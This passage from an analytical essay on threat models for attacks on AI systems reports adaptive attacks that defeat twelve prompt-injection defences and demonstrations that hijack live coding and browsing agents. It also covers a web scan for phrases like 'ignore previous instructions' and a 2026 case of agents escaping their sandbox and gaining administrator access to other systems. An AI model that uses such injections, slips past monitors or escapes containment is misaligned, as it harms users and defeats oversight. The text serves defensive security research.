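The argument has little bearing on a defence that fails. If the worst idealised attack succeeds 90% of the time, the worst realistic one could succeed anywhere from 0% to 90% of the time, because the idealised attack may need weights that nobody outside the company has, or more queries than the company allows. A developer who hardens the model against it may reduce the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs to prevent an attack that nobody can carry out.

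The other limit is that real attackers may do things that the idealised set leaves out. A defence against invisible changes to pixels guarantees nothing against a phisher who redesigns the whole page or a vandal who paints over a sign. Carlini and colleagues call the small-perturbation setting highly limited and say that success in it doesn't imply robustness to more realistic attacks. But they argue that failure in it almost certainly does imply failure against realistic attacks. An attacker who can change an image in any way can also change it slightly, so withstanding small changes is necessary for security.

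That argument holds only if both attackers know the same things. The attacker in the usual small-perturbation test knows more than most criminals do but has less freedom to alter the input, so each can carry out attacks that the other can't. A model can therefore pass the test and still be fooled by a visible change that takes no expertise, or fail it only because the tester had access to its weights.

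In practice, researchers can rarely calculate the supremum. As Schwinn and colleagues explain, an attack gives a lower bound on the damage that the worst case could do. A certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no permitted change can do more than a stated amount of damage, gives an upper bound. The gap between the two is often wide. Most certification methods don't scale to large datasets or need a great deal of extra computation, and language models make both problems worse. In most papers, then, "withstands the whole set" means only that the researchers tried some attacks and none worked, so the strength of the evidence depends on how hard they tried.

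### Twelve defences under stronger attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each one. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

Three of the defences add text to the model's prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted parts, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds wording that an algorithm has optimised against known jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that screen the model's inputs or outputs.

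The last two defences rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text; if the model fails to repeat the key, the text probably contains instructions. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the material. If the agent tries to take the same action both times, the action probably came from instructions in the material.

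Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. The first followed gradients, and they tried it only on RPO. The second was a language model that they trained by reinforcement learning. It proposed a prompt, received the response and a score, and learned to write prompts that scored better. The third was a search attack in which a language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, using up to 800 queries. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people who entered an online contest with 20,000 dollars in prizes.

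The table shows how often prompt injection worked in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents that use tools such as email and calendars. The fixed attack is a stock text that comes with AgentDojo. Nasr and colleagues ran both attacks themselves, so the fixed-attack figures don't come from the original papers.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search attack |
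|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The other defences did no better. Fixed attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, while the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. The trained attacker succeeded against RPO 98% of the time and against Circuit Breakers and StruQ every time. It could switch the model from the user's task to the attacker's about as well with Data Sentinel in place as with no defence.

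The results for GPT-5 Mini without any defence show most clearly how a weak test can mislead. The fixed attack never worked on it, but the search attack succeeded three times in four. A developer who added a useless filter and ran only the fixed attack could therefore have reported perfect security. A fixed list of attacks tests only whether a system can handle those attacks, and a defence trained on similar examples has a good chance of passing.

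The gap between fixed attacks and the search attack is wider in some of the paper's results than in others. For the first two prompting defences, the paper compares a success rate "as low as 1%" for fixed attacks with more than 95% for the search attack. The 1% comes from running Spotlighting on the MetaSecAlign model, which already had a defence built in. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting only reduced the fixed attack's success rate from 30% to 28%, so even the fixed attack would have shown how little Spotlighting helped.

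PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence. Nasr and colleagues believe that a bigger budget would also defeat GPT-5 Mini, though they didn't test this. They left out defences that make the agent fix its plan before it reads any untrusted material, because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. Such defences suit only some tasks, but in those tasks they work whatever the attacker writes, which is what researchers who study worst-case attacks hope for. Because these defences were left out, the twelve broken ones aren't a fair sample of all defences.

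At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them. Hundreds of people had a chance at each scenario, which inflates their collective success rate. The best contestant who tried all 29 scored 75%. Most individual attempts failed, and against MELON no more than 2.4% of submissions worked on any model.

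These results support Kerckhoffs's principle more than they support assuming the attacker has full knowledge. Contestants didn't know whether a defence was present. Against MELON on one model, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% with full details, so secrecy alone would have stopped relatively few attacks.

Contestants watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, and the search attack received each detector's confidence score. Someone who emails a malicious message to a stranger's assistant usually gets neither kind of feedback. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took between 13 and 46 queries, depending on the defence. Many attackers could send that many emails, but without feedback they might learn almost nothing from the failed attempts.

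### How hard is it to break?

Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. They therefore assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power. They cite Kerckhoffs for this too, although knowing a defence's design is a separate advantage from having the computing power to attack it. They accept defences that would take an infeasible amount of computation to break, as encryption does, but not one that can be broken with a day's work on rented hardware.

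People who want realistic threat models think the difficulty of an attack determines whether anyone will attempt it. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) respond to Nasr and colleagues by measuring effort. In their example, two models are asked to write a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth, but a test that allows ten attempts gives both the same score. They argue that a defender should aim to make attacks take too much effort to be worthwhile, and doesn't need perfect robustness.

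One study counted the arithmetic operations that three jailbreak methods needed on ten fairly small models. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a gradient attack took about 400 trillion operations to reach a 50% success rate, while an attack that wraps the request in templates took about 23 trillion. The template attack also succeeded more often within ten attempts, 94% of the time against 73%. A sensible attacker would therefore use the templates.

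But the same experiments show why a defender might also want to test the gradient attack, which takes more resources. Extra safety training on another small model, Qwen3-4B, somewhat increased the resources needed for the two less demanding attacks, but it also raised the gradient attack's success rate from 36% to 67%. A developer who tested only the attacks that criminals seemed likely to use would have recorded an improvement and missed the new weakness.

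The attacks in this study also require too little computing to deter anyone. A gradient run covering 200 harmful requests took three to ten hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly one to three minutes per request. If attackers stay away from such models, the reason must be something other than computing, such as the labour of building the attack or the risk of getting caught.

Realists can also point out that defenders can respond after an attack, as makers of spam filters do. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore want researchers who propose a new attack to consider whether simple rules would stop it soon after its first success. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers, which is close to the realist view. But a quick response helps little when the first successful attack does the damage, for instance when an agent has already sent a customer's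 records to a stranger.

### The argument from tractability

Against image models, a few lines of code could find a near-worst-case attack. Automated attacks on language models are slower and less reliable, and skilled people often outperform them. One well-known gradient method takes 500 steps, each with 512 queries, to find a suffix of 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a position paper first released in 2025, concludes that the field has taken on problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate than its earlier ones. The earlier problems are not solved either, since small perturbations remain an open problem after a decade of work and many evaluations of defences still lack rigour.

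Jailbreaks show the change most clearly. An attack on an image classifier aims for a wrong label and has to keep its changes to the image small, because replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and getting "dog" is not an attack. A jailbreak succeeds if the model produces something harmful, but "harmful" has no formal definition. There is also no obvious limit to put on the prompt, because the model should never produce harmful output, whatever the user types. Even what counts as an attack is unsettled, since a user can get harmful output by supplying a harmful passage and asking the model to repeat it, which reveals nothing new.

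Researchers first judged whether a jailbreak had worked by searching the reply for certain phrases, and later by asking another language model. These judges often count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even a useless one, and attackers can fool them. If a defence filters replies with a model much like the judge, it may score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful replies the judge misses.

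The paper covers five more cases. In one, developers try to release a model that stays safe even if someone retrains it. The attacker may change the weights as well as the prompt, so an evaluator often has to search a space with a thousand times as many dimensions. Poisoning has become harder to study because language models are trained in several stages, and a later stage can overwrite what an attacker planted earlier. Checking the effect properly would require training a second, clean model, which can cost millions of dollars.

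Two cases concern training data. Membership inference is the attempt to tell whether a particular text was in a model's training set. That question was clear when datasets were small and distinct, but it is less clear now because a model may know the plot of Harry Potter from reviews and encyclopedia articles without having seen the book. Unlearning used to mean removing the influence of one record, and exact methods for that exist. Developers now want to remove whole subjects, such as biological weapons, while keeping related knowledge of biology.

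Prompt injection, the remaining case, is a partial exception because its goal is often clear. For example, an agent either sends the forbidden email or doesn't. But it is hard to build a realistic environment for the agent and to compare results from commercial products that change without notice.

Rando and colleagues recommend that every paper say whether it studies real-world security or seeks scientific understanding, and that readers judge it accordingly. They think an attack on a vaguely defined target can be worth publishing when the harm is clear and immediate. For scientific work, they prefer formal sub-problems that researchers can measure, as they once did with small perturbations. They argue that if the field can't make progress on these, it has little hope of making progress on the broader problems.

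Schwinn and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions. They recommend testing one kind of harm at a time, on models anyone can download, with shared leaderboards. One current benchmark counts reproducing copyrighted text as a failure of robustness, so a model whose developer never trained it to refuse such requests will score badly even though no attack has weakened it. Schwinn and colleagues present simple objectives as a complement to broader tests, so that not every paper must address the whole problem.

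They also describe a way to check evaluations that worked for images but is unreliable for language models. With images, a researcher could remove the limit on how much the attacker may change the picture. The attacker could then swap in a different picture and should always succeed, so if the attack still failed, the evaluation was faulty. With language models, even an attacker who may type anything often fails without a lot of manual work, so a failure may be due more to a weak attack than to a strong defence.

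Rando and colleagues raise the main objection themselves, which is that the field may look less orderly because it has finally turned to real security problems. They also discuss the view that newer models are harder to attack. They reply that this may be true on average, but most models still produce harmful output under some attack, and rare failures matter more as models become more capable.

The record on small perturbations is a problem for the tractability argument. A clear definition let researchers see that they were failing, which is useful, but it hasn't given them a solution. The leading defence for handwritten digits hasn't been broken under the threat model it was designed for, but it failed when Gilmer and colleagues drew a line across the image.

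A realistic test can also be well defined, as the phishing contest was. Rando and colleagues' own account of prompt injection supports this, since the success of an injection is often easy to measure. The products that matter most are harder to test this way, because outsiders may not be able to tell which version they are testing.

### Three questions of fact

Part of this dispute is about what research is for, which evidence can't settle. The rest depends on three factual questions, one of which is what attackers of deployed systems do. If they already adapt their methods to each defence, the attackers in Nasr and colleagues' tests are realistic. If standard attacks still work, developers have easier problems to fix first.

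Another question is what access attackers have, including how many attempts they get and what they learn from each. When a defence passes a worst-case test, the containment argument holds whatever the answer is. But a defence that fails may still be good enough if outsiders can't get the knowledge or feedback that the successful attack needed.

The last question is whether idealised results carry over to deployed systems. An attack that works on a standalone model may fail against a product with filters and human reviewers, and a defence that ranks first on a benchmark may not protect the product at all. If attacks and defences rank in mostly the same order on deployed systems, developers can use simple tests to judge security with little effort. Otherwise, choosing a defence from a leaderboard may make a developer no safer than choosing one at random.

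## What attackers of deployed AI have been seen to do

Researchers would disagree less about threat models if they knew what attackers of deployed AI systems do. Little public evidence exists, and much of it mixes demonstrations by researchers with crimes. Lists of "real-world" attacks often contain more demonstrations than crimes. A researcher who takes over a commercial AI agent and reports the flaw to its maker shows that the attack is possible, while a thief who does the same thing also shows that somebody thought the attack was worth the trouble.

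### Phishing pages that confused a detector

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the logs of a commercial phishing detector run by a security company they don't name. The detector passes a picture of each web page to several image classifiers, which identify logos, compare the page with genuine sites and look for login forms. The system then gives the page a score and, if the score is clear, blocks or allows the page automatically. Otherwise, an analyst looks at the page, and the system learns from the analyst's decision.

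They limited the search to the 40 websites that phishers imitated most. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs and left 9,174 to the analysts because it could not classify them confidently. Two of them independently checked whether each of these screenshots could be an adversarial example, and met regularly to settle disagreements. They stopped at 100 candidates, after about 4,600 screenshots. The rest of those had been hard to classify because they looked unlike anything in the detector's training data, for instance because a company had a new logo or, like Netflix, kept changing its background.

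The table shows what the phishers had done on the 100 pages. The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tricks.

| What the phisher did | Pages |
|---|---|
| Altered the lettering of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the image | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
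| Duplicated forms or images | 10 |
| Put a pattern in the background | 8 |
| Disguised login words, as in "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masked part of the picture | 3 |

Most of these tricks stop software from reading the text in an image, and phishers have used them for decades. None of the pages showed clear signs of gradient methods. But Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't rule such methods out, because it is extremely hard to tell a computed change from an educated guess without asking the attacker. They still think it sensible to conclude that phishers prefer easy tricks that work.

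The sample is also limited to pages that the detector was unsure of, so an attack that made the detector confident that a page was harmless would never have reached the analysts. Two people looking at screenshots could also have missed a change too small to see, although an ordinary-looking page that confused the detector would have been suspicious in itself. The study is good evidence that phishers use crude tricks and that these cause a commercial detector some trouble, but much weaker evidence about how often anyone uses gradients.

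Before turning to the logs, the same authors searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI failures. In August 2022 it held more than 1,600 reports. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. A journalist describing a fraud would probably use neither term, so the low counts partly reflect word choice.

The paper also describes Facebook's experience, which fits the phishing study. Bots and automated scripts target the site constantly, and most of the malicious activity comes from fake or hijacked accounts. This is a company's account of its own defences (one co-author worked at Meta), but the company has no obvious reason to make its attackers sound unsophisticated.

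### What practitioners report

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) questioned 139 people for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, before some of them ran the survey of 271 practitioners about access. Of the 139, 24 (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented their AI systems or workflows, and eight of those 24 had seen it happen more than four times.

Only five of them described an attack on machine learning itself, or 3.6% of everyone questioned. Nine left the description blank or gave one too vague to classify. Six described data breaches, which probably had nothing to do with machine learning, and four described ordinary security problems such as intruders using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

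Three of the five cases were evasion. One person described job seekers spamming a recruitment system to improve their chances. The other two described self-driving vehicles that misread images and planned dangerous routes, but doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The remaining two were poisoning. One was a vague report of models "being retrained to provide false outputs". In the other, staff who labeled training data for a partner company feared that automation would replace them and either stalled or sabotaged the work.

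The sabotage is a realistic attack that few people would think to test for. The labellers didn't need to understand the model or break in, because the company had given them write access to the labels. They also had a motive unrelated to profit.

Some survey respondents mentioned attacks only later, when asked how relevant particular threats were to them. One had watched users try out different comments to learn what triggered the company's abuse and spam filters, and share what they found with others. This is query-only evasion, done manually by many users, although the respondent mentioned it under a question about membership inference. Another had seen an overabundant family of malware make a new model worse than the last, which looked like poisoning but was caused by a badly configured filter.

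Grosse and colleagues warn that their survey's count may be too low, since as many as 35 of the respondents were academics without industry experience. The count could also be too high, because they recruited partly in online groups for practitioners, including one for a toolkit that tests model robustness, where people who worry about attacks are likely to gather. About half of the respondents thought an attack on their AI systems was unlikely in the next twelve months, and 17.2% thought it was likely.

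### Eight supposed real-world cases

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) re-examines cases that others had presented as real. It counts a case as real-world only if it happened to an unwilling business, government or other organisation and the person behind it intended harm.

They took most of their cases from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the research organisation MITRE, and added some well-known papers that claimed to be practical. They then labelled each case with any of six objections:

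- The attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal.
- The attack wouldn't have achieved what a real attacker wants.
- Defences outside machine learning could largely have prevented it.
- It took place only in an academic setting with curated data.
- Academics carried it out without malice, in a simulation or on a live product.
- An outsider found the weakness and told the victim, and nobody confirmed that a criminal had used it.

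Only the last three objections concern whether a malicious attack took place, and at least one of them applies to six of the eight cases.

Three of the six cases were experiments. Researchers copied a translation service for one language pair, designed a printed patch for a hat that hides the wearer from face recognition, and played a sound that made a voice-recognition system accept the wrong speaker. The other three were disclosures. Researchers got malware past the antivirus product Cylance by adding text that the product's list of harmless programs relied on. Others trained a copy of Proofpoint's spam filter from data that the product left in emails, and used the copy to find messages that the real filter would let through. The last disclosure was that a face-recognition service had left its code and training data open to anyone online.

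The first of the two remaining cases was plainly a crime. Fraudsters in China stole photographs of other people and used deepfakes to pass a tax office's face check, then submitted false invoices worth 77 million dollars. In the second, Google accused Microsoft in 2011 of copying its search results for use in Bing. Microsoft denied copying them in the way Google described, and nobody went to court. Raff and colleagues add that neither company needed machine learning to do what it did.

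The selection rules help explain why the count is only two out of eight. Raff and colleagues left out attacks that relied on human effort alone, such as the one in which Twitter users deliberately fed bad data to Microsoft's chatbot Tay, a live product, and taught it to post racist messages. The phishing study suggests that we should expect manual attacks like this. Because the list excludes them, it can show only that sophisticated attacks are rare in the record, not that attacks on AI are rare overall.

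The same paper rates poisoning as unrealistic for the average company, with a probability close to zero. It recommends that companies cryptographically sign each piece of data and its label so that later tampering can be detected. Signing wouldn't have stopped the labellers in the survey, because their false labels would have carried valid signatures. The paper acknowledges that labellers can poison data, and suggests giving the same item to several of them.

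### Why the frequency of attacks matters

Hardening a model usually makes it less accurate, so a company needs to know how often attackers strike. Raff and colleagues work out a break-even point. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model on ordinary inputs, *p* the share of all inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy that the company gives up by hardening the model. Every attack fools the ordinary model, while the hardened model does no worse on attacks than on anything else. If all mistakes cost the same, the expected cost per input is

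$$(1-p)(1-A) + p$$

for the ordinary model and 1 − *A* + *z* for the hardened one. Hardening therefore pays when

$$A\,p > z$$

In their example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs. The hardened model then has to be more than 94.05% accurate to be worth having. That is before counting the cost of training, which they say can easily be 100 to 1,000 times higher for the hardened model.

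A successful attack often costs more than an ordinary mistake, as the authors point out. If it costs *k* times as much, the same reasoning gives

$$z < \frac{k\,p\,A}{1 - p + k\,p}$$

If *k* = 10 and the other figures stay the same, the company could give up 8.7 points of accuracy instead of 0.95. So a bank that loses a lot of money to each fraud may have reason to harden its model even if attacks are rare.

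Hardly anyone outside the companies can estimate *p*. The phishing study doesn't give it, because it covered only uncertain pages, and the survey counted people who had seen attacks, not the attacks themselves. Raff and colleagues used their own judgement to fill in their risk table. They recommend that companies check a random sample of their models' decisions by hand, which would at least give an upper bound on *p*.

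### Whether anyone would copy a model

Raff and colleagues also consider model stealing unrealistic for most targets. A thief spends time and money on a copy that is no better than the original and that falls behind as the owner improves the original. Building a competing model may be easier. The translation experiment copied translation for one pair of languages, but a service that handles over 100 languages has about 5,000 pairs, and a thief would need sentences to translate for each of them.

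This assumes that the thief wants the whole product. Someone who needs only one pair of languages can ignore the other 4,999. A rival developer may instead want many good answers on which to train its own model, and would compare the price of the queries with the price of paying people to write the same material. If the queries are much cheaper, copying makes sense even though the result is worse than the original.

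Practitioners in the 139-person survey disagreed on this point, and their reasons fit the cost argument. Some feared competitors could match their results with little effort. Others said they replaced their models so often that a copy would soon be worthless.

### Demonstrations on live agents

Security researchers carried out most of the well-documented attacks on AI agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, NVIDIA and several universities and security companies, analyses eleven attacks that it calls "real-world". All of them concern tools that people use, but the references lead to disclosures by the researchers who found the attacks. Ten are from Johann Rehberger's blog, Embrace the Red, and one is from the security company Zenity. The paper also lists Embrace the Red among its authors' affiliations.

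| Target | Where the instructions were | What the researcher achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A message to the user | Private data left in a link that the user clicked |
| ChatGPT's memory | A document or website | Later conversations went to an outside server |
| ChatGPT Operator | A GitHub issue | The agent copied personal details from a logged-in site |
| DeepSeek | An uploaded text file | Takeover of the user's account |
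| Claude Code | A file of code | Secret keys leaked through network lookups |
| Cursor | A Jira ticket | Passwords and cloud credentials leaked |
| Devin (first attack) | A website | The agent put its files online |
| Devin (second attack) | A platform such as GitHub | The agent sent out stored secrets |
| Amp | Text that the agent read | The agent changed its own settings and ran outside code |
| Command-line tools | Text that the tool processed | Control codes manipulated the user's terminal |
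| Computer-use agents | A web page | The agent pasted and ran a hidden command |

None of these attacks needed the model's weights. Several depended on a mistake in the software around the model. For example, Claude Code required human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but allowed one common network command without it. The Copilot attack needed the user to click a link, and the Cursor attack worked only if the developer had switched off approval for the ticketing tool or for almost everything.

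*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes from cases like these that developers should treat the model as a component that attackers can control. Ordinary software outside the model, called a reference monitor, would check each action the agent proposes against an explicit policy and block any that the policy forbids, whether the cause was a prompt injection or the agent's own error. In the paper's analysis, all eleven attacks let information flow where it shouldn't, and in at least six the agent had more permissions than its task required.

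The paper proposes three mechanisms and says that none is ready. One is to separate instructions from data. This is hard because a language model reads both as a single stream of text, and because a useful agent sometimes has to follow instructions it finds, such as those in a software manual. Another is to give the agent only the permissions its task needs. A developer can list a phone app's permissions in advance, but an agent's task changes during the conversation, so something has to translate the user's requests into a formal policy. If a second language model does this, an attacker may be able to fool it too.

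The last mechanism is to label each piece of data with its source and control where it may go. Because a language model mixes everything it reads, it is safest to assume that its output carries every label of its input. Before long everything has every label, which makes the labels useless.

The eleven cases support the claim that flaws outside the model can turn a prompt injection into a theft. They are weaker evidence that the three mechanisms would stop a large share of attacks, because the authors reasoned through each case instead of building a system and attacking it. For ChatGPT Operator, they concede that asking the user to confirm every step would be a poor solution and that finding a better one is an open problem.

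The paper also discusses an incident that caused real harm without an outside attacker. In 2026, OpenAI's own agents, running in internal tests with some safeguards switched off, got around their network restrictions through a shared service for software packages. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Critics took this as a sign that capable models will escape any container. The paper instead points to specific flaws in OpenAI's container: the shared service could make outside connections on the agents' behalf, and agents in supposedly separate runs could use it to exchange messages. Both readings are compatible with the facts, but the incident is hard to fit into any threat model that starts from a human attacker's goals.

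### Prompt injection on the open web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) examines whether anyone besides researchers plants instructions for AI systems. The team scanned 1.2 billion addresses, about half of an October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases that suggest an injection, including many variants of "ignore previous instructions". More than half of the matches were harmless, for example because they appeared in a tutorial or in news about prompt injection. The rest were 12,075 real injections on 9,676 pages, about eight pages per million. Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections.

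Site operators planted 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl sample. Another 18% were in material that sites hosted for others, such as job advertisements, and only 2% came from users, for instance in comments. The typical injection therefore comes from a site operator who wants to interfere with visiting bots.

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by aim, and some have more than one. The largest group, with 8,894, is meant to disrupt the visiting system, nearly always by making it produce meaningless text such as a string of random numbers. Of these, 157 tell the system to run commands, some of which would delete files or database tables. Another 4,093 forbid the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 are meant to expose bots, for example by telling any AI to include a certain word in its reply. A further 1,521 are meant to improve the reputation of a product,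 website or job applicant. Only 13 are meant to extract information, with nine requesting the system's own instructions and four requesting secrets.

The authors class disruption as offensive, but a site owner who feeds junk data to a scraper that ignores the site's rules would probably call it self-defence. The authors themselves see most of this activity as a conflict between content owners and automated data collection, so the number of "offensive" injections is a poor guide to the number of malicious ones.

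In at least eight of the eleven demonstrations on agents, the researcher obtained the victim's data. On the open web, fewer than one injection in a thousand is designed to steal data. One explanation is that researchers pick the most alarming attack available, while people who run websites mostly want bots to leave them alone. The web search also covered public pages, where data thieves have little reason to plant injections. Someone who wants a particular company's secrets would send an email, file a ticket or add a line to a shared document, and none of these is likely to turn up in a public archive.

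According to the paper, 99% of the injections try to replace the system's task outright. The search method may account for part of that, because the phrases it looked for included commands to ignore earlier instructions. It would have missed a politely worded request to copy in another address.

The injections that people actually plant rarely work. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing them. Some smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, which helps a model tell hidden notes from content. These figures apply only to stock phrases that thousands of pages share, and 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. Nasr and colleagues' tests showed that a model that resists stock phrases may still fail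 against an attacker who adapts.

### Why the record favours crude attacks

Defenders notice an attack when it looks odd, as a page with a blurred logo does, or when it does visible damage. Nobody has a reason to inspect a page that a filter passes with high confidence, and a victim who types in a password is unlikely to ask how the page got through.

Victims who notice something wrong may not know whether it was an attack, like the engineers who couldn't say whether someone had tampered with their self-driving cars. Those who know they were attacked may keep it to themselves. Grosse and colleagues didn't ask for names, but one person still refused to take part because of confidentiality.

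Counting published cases gives a poor estimate of how common each type of attack is, because the people who publish them have their own interests. Security companies sell protection, and their clients would rather not hear that a product missed something. Researchers gain more from a dramatic takeover of a famous product than from a list of failed attempts. These interests don't make the reports false, and the demonstrations on agents are detailed enough for developers to check.

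A lack of public reports is weak evidence that no attacks have happened if victims rarely detect and report them. Suppose that for any one attack there is a 5% chance that the victim notices it, works out what happened and publishes. There is then a 60% chance that ten attacks would produce no public report. Someone who initially thought ten attacks and none equally likely should, after seeing no reports, still put the chance of ten at 37%. If half of all attacks were made public, that chance would instead fall to about one in a thousand.

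A lack of reported attacks is therefore stronger evidence that none happened when the attacks would be hard to hide. Investigators would examine a crash caused by an altered road sign, but nobody would investigate a phishing page with a few pixels computed to evade a detector.

### Evidence that would identify the method

Apruzzese and colleagues point to early work on digital forensics for AI, which might one day help investigators distinguish changes an attacker computed from changes that worked by luck. For a phishing page, an investigator would need the exact version of the detector that scored it and the original image, since a screenshot may lose small changes. They could then make thousands of random changes of the same size to a clean copy of the image. If hardly any of these moved the detector's score as far as the phisher's change did, the phisher probably didn't find that change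 by guessing.

Even that wouldn't prove that the phisher used gradients, because repeated queries to the detector can reveal equally effective changes. A long series of nearly identical pages in the detector's logs before the successful one suggests a search, while success on the first attempt suggests that the phisher practised on a substitute model. The best evidence would be the phisher's own software, which the police may find on a seized computer but a security company almost never sees.

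Finding hidden text aimed at an AI agent proves only that somebody tried to attack it. To establish that the attack succeeded, investigators need a record of what the agent read, what it then did, what permissions it had and what data left the system. They also need some sign of who planted the text, because a researcher's test and a thief's first attempt can look the same in the logs.

Copying is easier to prove if the owner prepares for it. Raff and colleagues suggest keeping a clean archive of the data offline and putting deliberate marks in the working copy, so that the owner can recognise stolen material in somebody else's product. An owner who sells access to a model could likewise mark a few of its answers. Query logs alone are weaker evidence, since a customer who sends a million questions may be serving many users of their own.

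## How much access, knowledge and money attackers have

Past attacks are a poor guide to what attackers could do next, because attackers may start using a neglected method once somebody publishes a model or lifts a limit on queries. Researchers can also judge a threat model by comparing the access it assumes with the access companies give. For example, an attack that needs 500 queries fails if the target allows only ten.

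### What outsiders could reach in 2023

Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners from 21 April to 6 July 2023. Each participant described one AI project, including whether outsiders could send it inputs or see its outputs, weights and training data. The table shows how many projects gave outsiders the access that each attack requires.

| Attack | Access an outsider needs | Projects that gave it |
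|---|---|---|
| Full-knowledge evasion | Send inputs and read the weights | 4.1% |
| Query-only evasion | Send inputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Send inputs and see outputs | 35.3% |
| Poisoning | Reach the training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Reach the training data and send inputs later | 4.7% |

In 32.8% of projects, the most common arrangement, outsiders could send inputs and see outputs but nothing else. In 25.1%, they had no access. In another 7.4%, they could send inputs but saw nothing in return, so an attacker would have to work without feedback. Companies whose staff knew more about AI security gave outsiders no more or less access than other companies did, which suggests that business reasons decide who gets access.

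Grosse and colleagues recruited participants through personal contacts, social media and Slack groups for AI practitioners, and did not pay them. Just over three-quarters worked for companies based in Europe or North America. Only about half had a model in production, so some of the others may have described access that no outsider had yet tried to use.

The paper's margin of error of around six percentage points assumes a random sample. The 4.1% for full-knowledge evasion is only 11 people, so even if the sample had been random, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 2% to 7%. The percentages also include people who skipped the question in the total, which makes every kind of access look slightly rarer than it was among those who answered.

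A bigger problem for anyone using these figures today is that Grosse and colleagues did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with products such as ChatGPT. Each project also counts once, whether it has ten users or a hundred million. The survey therefore describes the typical company's own model, but an attacker may care much more about a few widely used products.

It also predates the widespread use of agents. If an agent reads email, anyone who knows the address can send it text, even if the agent's owner would say that outsiders have no access to the model.

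### Few queries or no limit

Participants also estimated how many queries an outsider could send. The table compares their answers with the lowest number of queries an attack needed in research papers, which Grosse and colleagues took from two literature reviews.

| Number of queries | Projects that allowed it | Query-only evasion papers | Model-stealing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
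| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.5% | – | – |

The attacks in eight of the 11 evasion papers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Fewer than one in twenty of the surveyed projects had set a limit in that range, though some participants gave no answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers have concentrated on this middle range, while companies mostly allow either very few queries or an unlimited number.

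This mismatch matters less than it seems, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system with no limit. Added together, the rows show that about 24% of projects allowed at least 1,000 queries. An attack that needed only a handful could reach up to 44%. That is a real gain for the attacker, but the 1,000-query attack was already practical against about half of the systems that accepted any queries.

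A company with no query limit can introduce one at any time, so Grosse and colleagues advise against basing a security assessment on a setting that somebody can change. An existing limit may also offer little protection, since an attacker with a hundred accounts can make 5,000 queries under a limit of 50 per account.

The survey also can't show how much an attacker would learn from each query. Grosse and colleagues dropped a planned question about whether systems hid their confidence scores, because trial runs showed it was too specific for some types of AI. Research papers are often unclear about such details too. Of 47 papers on stealing image classifiers, only a small fraction explicitly stated a threat model, according to *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, and some of these never tested the attack under the stated conditions.

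### How much training data an attacker can alter

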